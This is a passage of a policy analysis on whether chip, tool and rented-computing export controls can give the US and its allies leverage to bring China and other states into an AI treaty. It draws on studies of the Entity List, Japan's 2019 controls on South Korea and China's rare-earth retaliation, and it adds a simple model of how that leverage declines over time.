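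The increase in research spending is less certain than the increase in patents. The spending increase was no longer statistically significant when the researchers matched firms more closely by size, growth and earlier research. They followed the firms only until 2013 and leave open whether the new patents led to lasting technical progress. In 2007, Chinese suppliers could also get far more American help than they can today.

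#### The Entity List

Later studies compare Chinese companies on the Entity List with unrestricted ones, and they disagree about what happened to innovation. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank paper, found that it fell. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) found no increase. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* and *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* both found that it rose. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) studied the companies' finances instead.

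| Study | Sample | Method | Change after restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 182 restricted firms identified among about 28,000 that patent regularly | Difference-in-differences with matched firms | Patent applications down 9.9%, or 14.0% after adjusting for quality |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Chinese firms, 2015–2022 | Matching | No increase in research spending |
| *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* | Publicly traded manufacturers | Difference-in-differences | Research intensity up 16.58% the next year |
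| *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* | Publicly traded firms, 2017–2022 | Difference-in-differences | More patent applications and research |
| Albertson and colleagues | 149 restricted firms, 2012–2024 | Difference-in-differences | Revenue down 58%, employment 33% and assets 36% |

Some of the disagreement comes from what the studies measured. Research intensity is research spending divided by revenue, so it rises when revenue falls and spending doesn't. A company that kept its research budget unchanged and lost 14% of its revenue would show the same 16.58% increase. That figure alone is weak evidence that restricted companies did more research.

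Cao and colleagues offer another explanation, finding that the fall in patents came entirely from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Companies without such partners filed more patents after restriction, mostly because more of them filed at least one. This supports the idea that controls do the most damage when they remove know-how. It also means companies that have already learned to work without Americans have less to lose from the next control.

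Albertson and colleagues found a striking fall in revenue, but they could not tell whether restricted companies had moved business to new affiliates. If some had, the true loss was smaller. They also found no significant change in solvency, and concluded that the list makes companies smaller without usually driving them out of business. This second finding is less secure because they included only companies with at least three years of accounts after restriction, which excludes any that failed quickly.

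Despite these differences, the company that loses access tends to suffer, while the Chinese companies that could supply it tend to gain. Cao and colleagues found a modest rise in patents in fields that supply the restricted ones. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* found that when Washington restricted a Chinese company, its Chinese suppliers' shares returned 3.48% more than expected and its American suppliers' shares 2.93% less. This suggests that a ban on chipmaking tools would hurt SMIC and help the Chinese toolmakers hoping to sell to it.

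None of these studies measures the whole effect critics describe, and they may understate acceleration because they compare restricted companies with unrestricted ones. If Beijing responds to controls by subsidising the entire chip industry, both groups benefit, and the comparison misses some or all of the national response. The studies also cover many industries, and patents are a poor measure of whether anyone can build a reliable lithography machine.

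### Japan's controls on South Korea

In July 2019 Japan tightened export controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed: hydrogen fluoride, used to etch and clean wafers; photoresist, the light-sensitive coating; and fluorinated polyimide, used in displays. Japan required officials to review each export individually, which suggested that a ban could follow, though Haggard and Kim stress that it did not ban any of the chemicals.

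Makioka and Zhang (2023), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, found that Japanese exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell sharply, but exports of photoresist and polyimide did not. Asia Economy's *No Major Damage Reported... Ultimately, Both Countries Lose the Game* reports that South Korea's monthly imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride fell 87.1% within a year, from $5.29 million to $680,000. The Korean companies Soulbrain and Ram Technology had begun to make substitutes. Lee's *FKI "Despite Partial Success in Domesticizing Materials, Parts, and Equipment"* reports that imports of Japanese photoresist and polyimide rose.

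A year is remarkably fast, but Korean companies seem to have expanded production of materials they already knew how to make, with help from government subsidies. *Firm Responses to Export Controls* (Baek, Hayakawa and Park, 2026) found that publicly traded Korean firms able to make the controlled materials increased their tangible assets, such as buildings and machinery, but not their research spending.

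This is a warning about chokepoints that rest mainly on habit or price. Hydrogen fluoride resembles the etching and cleaning equipment that Chinese companies can already make, while photoresist is closer to lithography. The comparison is imperfect because Japan kept approving photoresist exports, so Korean companies had less reason to replace it. South Korea could also buy from any other country and had some of the world's best chipmakers to test its materials, and China would have neither advantage against a united coalition.

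### Banning finished chips

ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* opposes broad bans on AI chips but supports allied controls on the best chipmaking tools. It argues that refusing to sell China chips creates a market for Chinese designers, while refusing to sell it tools makes it harder for them to supply that market. One of its examples is Huawei's Ascend 910, which TSMC made in 2019. After American restrictions, Huawei moved production to mainland China and by 2022 was making the 910B, a slightly improved version.

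ITIF treats this as evidence that controls accelerated China's progress, but it is also evidence of delay. Huawei needed about three years to get slightly beyond where it was in 2019, while its foreign competitors moved to better processes. Controls can speed up Chinese production while slowing Chinese computing.

A ban on finished chips probably does little for Huawei's sales while China is short of chips, because Huawei can sell whatever it makes. Perry World House cites a report that Huawei will produce only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, with less than 1% of the computing capacity its American competitors will produce. The ban may matter more for software, because a developer who has adapted a model to run on Huawei's Ascend chips has less reason to go back to Nvidia. Once Huawei has chips to spare, a ban would also protect it from competition.

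#### The H20 and H200

Some people draw the opposite lesson and want to sell China enough chips to keep it dependent. In *The Burn and the Choke*, Camba (2026) argues that sales of weaker American chips keep Chinese companies tied to American hardware and software and discourage Beijing from abandoning them. The revenue also pays for the next generation of American chips.

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to comply with American limits. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* reports that officials came to see it as the last chokepoint in AI hardware, because companies use it to run finished models. In April 2025 the United States banned its export without a licence, and Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion loss. The United States reversed the ban that summer, but Chinese regulators then questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it.

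China also resisted the more powerful H200. Washington approved sales to selected Chinese customers in late 2025, subject to a fee. By June 2026 Beijing had still not approved any imports, according to Perry World House. Chinese officials were considering allowing the chip for advanced research while telling AI laboratories to run their finished models on Chinese hardware. Data-centre operators were under orders to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, and chipmakers were under a similar order for their tools. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China.

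This is a poor record for the policy of preserving dependence. Beijing limits how dependent the country may become on American chips, even though individual Chinese companies want them and ByteDance and Alibaba use them in data centres abroad. Perry World House compares Beijing's approach to a portfolio, in which China uses foreign chips to keep up in AI while it builds an industry to replace them. The sourcing orders came after years of American controls, so they don't show how Beijing would have treated a supplier that had never cut anyone off. But if the coalition offers a treaty bargain now, it should not expect chip deliveries to stop China from developing its own.

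### Banning new tools

Refusing to sell tools does more to limit China's chip output, but it also does more to help Chinese toolmakers. YMTC is the best test so far, because since 2022 it has received no new American equipment and no servicing for the American machines it already owned. CSIS counts Chinese flash memory, YMTC's main business, among the industries in which controls reversed progress. But by 2025, ITIF judged YMTC's high-density chips comparable to those of its Korean rivals. The company seems to have been set back and then recovered.

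YMTC was unusually well placed to recover. It had begun looking for replacements three years before the cutoff, and modern flash memory depends heavily on etching and deposition, where Chinese toolmakers are strongest. They are weaker in lithography. The Bernstein review cited by CSIS found that technical and market complexity predicted China's progress better than the presence of controls did.

In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous engineer who claims 30 years' experience in the field, argues that continued sales are the best protection for the lithography chokepoint. The engineer says Nikon's immersion machines are as good as ASML's, yet even Nikon can't get them into advanced factories. If so, a Chinese newcomer has little hope while ASML is allowed to sell, but a complete ban would remove ASML as a competitor.

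Continuing to sell lithography machines to China could plausibly slow the development of domestic ones, because Chinese chipmakers did avoid domestic machines while they could import better ones. But each imported machine also makes chips, perhaps enough for more than 100,000 accelerators a year. Continued sales would therefore protect the coalition's lead in lithography but reduce its lead in chips, and it needs both for a bargain. Beijing's sourcing order also guarantees domestic toolmakers some business whether or not ASML sells in China.

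Slow and partial bans are probably the worst choice. CSIS argues that half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of a strict policy, including Chinese investment in substitutes, and few of the benefits. Fedasiuk and Torres cite the Netherlands, which did not fully extend its controls until September 2024 and so gave Chinese companies two years to stockpile. A coalition that expects to withhold tools eventually will gain little by announcing it long in advance, although a government negotiating with reluctant allies may have no alternative.

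The refusal would also affect chips unrelated to AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and it couldn't expand that production without new machines. This gives allies and their manufacturers a reason to resist the policy.

### Ending service

Fedasiuk and Torres want the coalition to stop servicing the immersion machines that China already owns. These machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML's staff often do on site. If servicing continued, the machines could run indefinitely and undermine any ban on new ones. AEI's proposal would apply to machines good enough for advanced chips, whoever owned them, so a factory could not avoid it by using an unlisted company.

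@lithos_graphein, the source of the earlier warning that Shanghai Aishengna would take over the machines, thinks this would be a disaster for Washington. ASML would have to abandon about 350 machines, worth over $25 billion. The greater loss would be the data they generate, which ASML uses to improve its designs and keeps even from the factories that own the machines. With that data, the engineer argues, Aishengna could build the machines that the controls are meant to keep out of China.

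The claim about data is worth taking seriously, because servicing hundreds of machines would give Aishengna some of the factory experience that ASML relied on. But Aishengna may not be able to read the data that ASML hides from its customers, and ASML might be able to lock or erase it before leaving. The claim about taking machines apart is weaker, since Chinese owners could already dismantle a few if they were willing to lose the use of them.

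Both sides may be right, but about different periods. If yields began to deteriorate within 12 to 18 months, as the Dutch reporting cited earlier suggests, the cutoff would reduce China's chip output fairly soon. Aishengna's gains would come later and could be permanent. A government that expects the next few years to decide the future of AI might accept that tradeoff, but one that wants leverage over China into the late 2030s probably should not.

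There is little independent evidence to settle the dispute. Hindustan Times repeats the warning about Aishengna but attributes it to the same engineer, who uses a pseudonym, so outsiders can't check for a financial interest. ASML has an obvious financial interest, and its finance chief, Roger Dassen, warns that the MATCH Act would help Chinese toolmakers as well as cut ASML's income. But in July 2024, when investors were worried about China, he told them that ASML's forecasts depend on worldwide demand for wafers, regardless of which country makes them.

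Those two statements can both be true, because a ban could reduce sales for a few years before production moved elsewhere. But they suggest that the damage to ASML's research budget might be temporary. ASML's warning about Chinese toolmakers could still be true, even though the company has an interest in the outcome. The latest draft of the MATCH Act reportedly allows servicing by permission, which would let the coalition keep ASML's engineers servicing the machines and withdraw them later if it had to.

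### Retaliation through minerals

China can respond to pressure by withholding materials of its own. In October 2025, ten days after Washington issued its rule on affiliates of restricted companies, Beijing announced new licence requirements for rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets, and for products made with them. Within weeks, China got the American rule suspended for a year after talks in South Korea, where it agreed to suspend its own measures too.

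Camba concludes that the United States could keep up the pressure longer than China could. China refines most of the world's supply of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70%, but other countries have deposits and know the refining methods. They neglected both because Chinese supplies were cheap and reliable. After a dispute with China in 2010 sent prices up, by some estimates tenfold, Japan found other suppliers and paid for new production abroad.

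The argument that pressure speeds up the loss of control also applies to China. Liu and colleagues cite a study that found China's 2010 cuts to rare-earth exports encouraged other countries to develop new supplies and innovate in industries that use the metals. Restrictions can also hurt Chinese manufacturers. In August 2025, a disrupted shipment raised China's benchmark price for one important magnet material by about 40%, as traders held back stocks and processors delayed sales.

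The coalition would still have a difficult few years. American defence stockpiles of rare earths would last some manufacturers several months, and Hyundai and Kia hold about a year's supply for their electric and hybrid cars. Camba expects new refining projects in Canada, Australia, Norway and elsewhere to weaken China's position substantially by the early 2030s, if the projects reach their planned capacity. New supplies of light rare earths should come first. Heavy ones such as dysprosium and terbium will take longer, because they are harder to separate and almost all the processing is in China.

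That leaves a gap of perhaps four years or more between the end of the stockpiles and the arrival of enough new supply. Chip controls work more slowly, because factories and data centres keep the machines and chips they already have. A ten-year contest might favour the coalition, but its carmakers could run short of magnets long before China runs short of working lithography machines. Governments facing factory closures may settle before the chip controls take full effect.

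Camba's comparison also assumes that American chips stay well ahead and that allies remain united. The forecasts discussed earlier put large-scale production of 7 nm chips with Chinese immersion machines between 2032 and 2038. China could therefore lose much of its power over minerals shortly before the coalition loses some of its power over chips. Perry World House thinks fear of the rare-earth controls has already pushed Washington into relaxing its technology policy. If so, speeding up mineral refining would strengthen the coalition's bargaining position more than another chip restriction would, because Beijing would have less leverage to get the existing restrictions relaxed.

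## When to use the leverage

If the coalition waits too long, other countries will find good alternatives to its chips, but if it acts before there is an agreement to join, it may trade access to its chips for something other than membership. A simple model shows what determines the coalition's deadline for acting.

### An illustrative model

Let L(t) be what access to the coalition's chips is worth to a state after t years, compared with its best alternative. This is the A − B of earlier sections, except that it now changes with time. Suppose it shrinks at a steady rate:

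L(t) = L₀ × e^(−δt)

L₀ is the leverage today and δ is the rate of loss. If δ is 0.15, leverage falls by about 14% a year and halves in 4.6 years. If δ is 0.25, it falls by about 22% a year and halves in 2.8 years.

The state joins while L(t) is at least as large as C, the cost of membership. The last date on which the offer works is therefore

t* = ln(L₀ / C) / δ

With L₀ = 100 and C = 40, t* is 6.1 years if δ is 0.15 and 3.7 years if δ is 0.25. These inputs are invented, and nobody has measured δ for any country. Readers can use the model to see which quantities matter most, but not to predict a date.

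Pressure can raise δ by giving a state more reason to develop substitutes. It can also raise L₀ by closing off alternatives, such as renting chips abroad. Suppose tighter controls raise L₀ from 100 to 130 but also raise δ from 0.15 to 0.25. The tighter controls then give the coalition more leverage for the first 2.6 years and less after that. Its last chance to recruit the state comes after 4.7 years instead of 6.1. On these numbers, tightening helps only if the coalition can recruit the state soon.

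A state that has joined also faces an exit cost, S (D in an earlier section). It stays while L(t) + S is at least C. If S is 20, it stays until year 10.7 at the slower rate of loss and year 6.4 at the faster one. If S reaches 40, it stays even when the coalition's chips are worth nothing to it.

Treating S as fixed makes late deals look better than they are, because a new member has few institutions or contracts to lose by leaving. Suppose instead that S starts at zero and grows by 4 with each year of membership, reaching 40 after ten years. If the coalition's leverage declines at the slower rate, a state that joins within 5.5 years never has a reason to leave. A state that joins at the end of year six leaves within months, because leverage is falling faster than S is growing.

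| Years from today | δ = 0.15 | δ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Last date to recruit a state | 6.1 | 3.7 |
| Date a member leaves if S is fixed at 20 | 10.7 | 6.4 |
| Last date to recruit a state that will stay, if S grows by 4 a year | 5.5 | 1.3 |

When leverage falls quickly, the coalition can still recruit members for more than two years after it has lost the chance to retain them. This is the best reason in the model for moving early.

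### What the model leaves out

Leverage may fall suddenly. CSIS expects China to hide important breakthroughs until they are ready to use, so the United States might learn of them one or two years late. A coalition that planned to make its offer in year five could then find that China had stopped needing the offer in year four.

Growing demand for computing, by contrast, increases leverage. CSIS says that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 processors and cites estimates that a single leading model could need millions by 2030. Suppose this demand made access more valuable at a rate of 0.10 a year while better substitutes reduced its value at 0.15. The net rate of loss would be 0.05, and the state would still join after 18 years. If demand grew faster than the substitutes improved, leverage would grow over time. The effect of demand matters most for states that want to train leading models.

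In the model, what the state gives up by joining is also fixed, although the two sides could bargain over it. At the slower rate of loss, L is 30 after eight years, which is too little for a treaty that requires the state to give up 40 but enough for a less demanding one. A coalition that waits may therefore still get an agreement, but with weaker commitments. In the first year, the state gains far more from joining than it gives up, so the coalition will want to ask for more.

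States also learn from each other's deals. A government that sees its neighbour get chips in return for investment has good reason to refuse inspections. Just Security's *Trump's Chip Strategy Needs Recalibration* argues that Washington's reversals over Nvidia's H20 and H200 give customers every incentive to build ties with Huawei. How the coalition treats one buyer can therefore raise δ for others.

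### Four positions on timing

#### Trade now

An early trade is better because leaving the treaty gets harder over time, and because Washington may later allow the chips to be sold without getting a concession in return. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump suggested in November 2026 that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. He mentioned no commitment on AI in return. If the United States is going to allow the sales anyway, it would do better to ask for something while China still wants the chips.

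A government in a hurry may accept whatever the other side offers. Just Security criticises Trump for suggesting, after he met Xi Jinping in South Korea in 2025, that chip access was negotiable. It warns against trading such important technology for farm purchases or help with fentanyl. Its objection is mainly to what the US would get in return, and it accepts that chip access can be useful leverage. Inspections of large data centres would be a much better return than soybean sales.

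#### Hold until a treaty is ready

Some supporters of export controls see them as a precondition for a mutual pause in AI development. They argue that governments disarm as part of an arms-control treaty, not before it. If the United States let China catch up in computing first, China would be well placed to race and would have little reason to stop. In the model, the controls affect C, because a country that expects to lose a race gives up less by ending it. Supporters add that the United States has already suffered most of the diplomatic damage from its controls and would not win back China's trust by lifting them.

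Critics reply that an agreement needs trust as well as leverage, and that the United States lacks trust more than leverage. Lifting controls might restore some of that trust. They also point out that neither the Biden nor the Trump administration adopted its controls to negotiate a pause. And a large American lead means that the United States would give up more by pausing, and China less.

Holding also uses up time. If governments need three years to write and ratify a treaty, a t* of 6.1 years leaves about three years to recruit members, and a t* of 3.7 years leaves about eight months. Holding makes sense if someone is already writing the treaty, but otherwise the coalition is just letting its leverage decline.

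#### Tighten first

Congress is close to adopting this position, although it aims to limit Chinese AI and chipmaking and is not pursuing a treaty. Immersion machines sold today will keep making chips for years, so a ban preserves leverage that the coalition could not recover later. The ban may also take effect at a good moment. Hindustan Times quotes David Dai of Bernstein saying that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have.

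The restrictions on rented computing could matter sooner. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If the United States enforces its November rule, China will have much more to gain from a deal that restores access.

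However, Chinese companies are already adapting. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that the new restrictions have slowed some Chinese models, that Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on its own chips, and that DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. Some of this would have happened anyway, but this kind of change raises δ.

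Controls written into law are also hard to trade away. Neither the House nor the Senate text of the MATCH Act provides for lifting its controls if China joins an AI agreement. Congress could fix this by allowing exemptions for countries that join a specified treaty and pass its inspections.

#### Rely on other incentives

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that "any single point of control will be circumvented" and gives three reasons to doubt that chips will remain a chokepoint. Smugglers evade the controls, developers can improve models through better algorithms and design without more computing power, and countries gain from AI by using it widely, which often requires only small models.

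Chatham House suggests that governments could also set computing thresholds for training, limit who may query powerful models and at what scale, and check the identity of cloud customers. It advises middle powers to diversify their digital infrastructure because they can't rely on US policy staying the same.

This is a better argument against relying on chips alone than against using them at all. Chatham House accepts that export controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources. The thresholds and cloud checks it proposes would be hard to impose on a country with plenty of chips from an independent supplier, so they depend partly on the chokepoint they are meant to supplement.

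DeepSeek is Chatham House's main example of a company adapting to weaker hardware. But Business Standard reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies developed their latest models with banned Blackwell chips. If he is right, smuggling or renting chips is an even bigger problem than Chatham House suggests, but having the best chips also matters more.

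For a treaty, the other incentives, such as money and military protection, would raise the exit cost. In the model, raising S from 20 to 30 keeps a member in the treaty 2.8 years longer at the faster rate of loss and 4.6 years longer at the slower one. But somebody has to pay for these incentives, and a government with little fear of AI will ask for a lot. Chips are most useful for getting such a government to join, while the other incentives are more useful for keeping it in the treaty.

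### There is no agreement to join

Countries can't use leverage to bring others into an agreement that doesn't exist. A treaty limiting advanced AI would almost certainly need both the United States and China, but so far they have agreed mainly to keep talking.

Trump and Xi discussed AI safeguards in Beijing in May 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that they signed nothing, and that the chips Washington had licensed for China still had not shipped by September. That month, officials from both countries held their first AI dialogue as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

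The two governments announced a continuing dialogue days later, when Xi visited Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical except that the White House says "super intelligence" where Beijing says "AI". Both promised to exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents. In a November speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Shared testing methods could become part of a treaty, but neither government has promised to hold back a model that fails the tests.

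Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit there that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules.

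Both governments had said the next round of the dialogue would take place by the end of November, but by 4 December no report had appeared of a round separate from the summit. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that safety talks had probably become less likely after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She said Beijing could see the infighting in Washington and didn't know whom to talk to.

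### Whether chip controls are on the table

Officially, Trump and Xi are not negotiating over chips. CNA found no mention of chips in Trump's opening remarks in Shenzhen or in China's account of the meeting. Bessent said afterwards that he expected no change in policy on Nvidia's exports (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*).

Chip controls are part of the October 2025 trade truce, which suspended the American rule on affiliates and China's rare-earth controls. The truce now runs until 10 January 2027. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that Beijing has also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January. China's commerce ministry says the November rule on rented computing violates the leaders' understandings and has threatened countermeasures. Trump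 put off tougher chip limits before the Shenzhen meeting, saying he didn't want to "insult China just before you get there".

The two governments are therefore already trading chip controls for minerals and calmer relations, but neither has publicly offered to trade chip controls for rules on AI. Holding the first AI dialogue inside the trade talks could make such an offer easier, because the same officials can discuss both. However, a quarrel over tariffs could also disrupt the talks on safety.

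Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. They would meet less than four weeks before the truce expires and shortly before a new Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers takes office. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects relations to become more confrontational then. The leaders could plausibly extend the truce and put their understanding on military AI in writing. They can't conclude a treaty bargain in Miami, because their officials haven't drafted a treaty.

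Congress may also have narrowed what Trump can offer. If the AI Overwatch Act becomes law in December, its ban on selling Blackwell chips to China will last until at least June 2028. Trump could still allow the sales he described as possible in two years, but a three-year wait would run past the end of his term in January 2029.

### Supplier states, data-centre hosts and China

The coalition should first approach the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, because without these suppliers it has much less to offer or withhold. It mostly doesn't need to use chips to persuade them, but they resent American pressure.

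Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*, relaying a Politico report, shows how poorly Europe has received the current approach. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said allies should agree on export controls instead of having them imposed. When European officials complained to the White House, it told them the MATCH Act was Congress's idea. Senator Pete Ricketts, the bill's main sponsor, said he would not change it to protect European industry.

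If the bill passes in late December with the House's 240-day deadline, allies will have until about August 2027 to adopt matching controls. The United States could use those negotiations to agree on terms for jointly lifting the controls for a country that joined an AI treaty. Just Security favours treaty-level commitments among allies over ad hoc coordination, and these terms would be a good subject for such a commitment. Settling them early would also make a later offer to China more believable.

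Data-centre hosts are the best candidates for an early trade, because nobody knows when China will have enough chips to supply them. The November rule gives Washington something to offer them. The Vanguard USA reports a 60-day comment period, which runs until about 18 January 2027, so the rule's terms could still change.

Hosts have also shown some willingness to accept monitoring without a treaty. Days before the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. American companies exempt from the new licence requirement must report monthly, according to Katten. Such reports could supply data for a treaty's chip registry.

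The coalition could offer two-year licences in return for inspections, with a written promise of longer-term supply to any host that ratifies a later treaty. The host would start training inspectors and keeping records now, so it would have more to lose by leaving, even before it formally joined. But the licences would have to expire so that the host still had a reason to ratify.

The coalition should time its offers to China differently for each kind of access. Nvidia's H200 gives the coalition little leverage because Beijing would rather its companies used Chinese chips. Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Lithography machines will probably keep their value into the 2030s, but the coalition can't take them back once they are delivered, so it should withhold them until a treaty with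 working inspections is in force.

Rented computing is the most promising thing to offer China early, because the supplier can cut off a company that breaks the terms. Washington could license some of this access to companies that let outside experts test their models before release, which would build on a subject Bessent already wants to discuss. No official is known to have proposed this, and it would reverse the purpose of the November rule. It would also help Chinese laboratories build stronger models, so the tests would have to be good enough to justify that risk.
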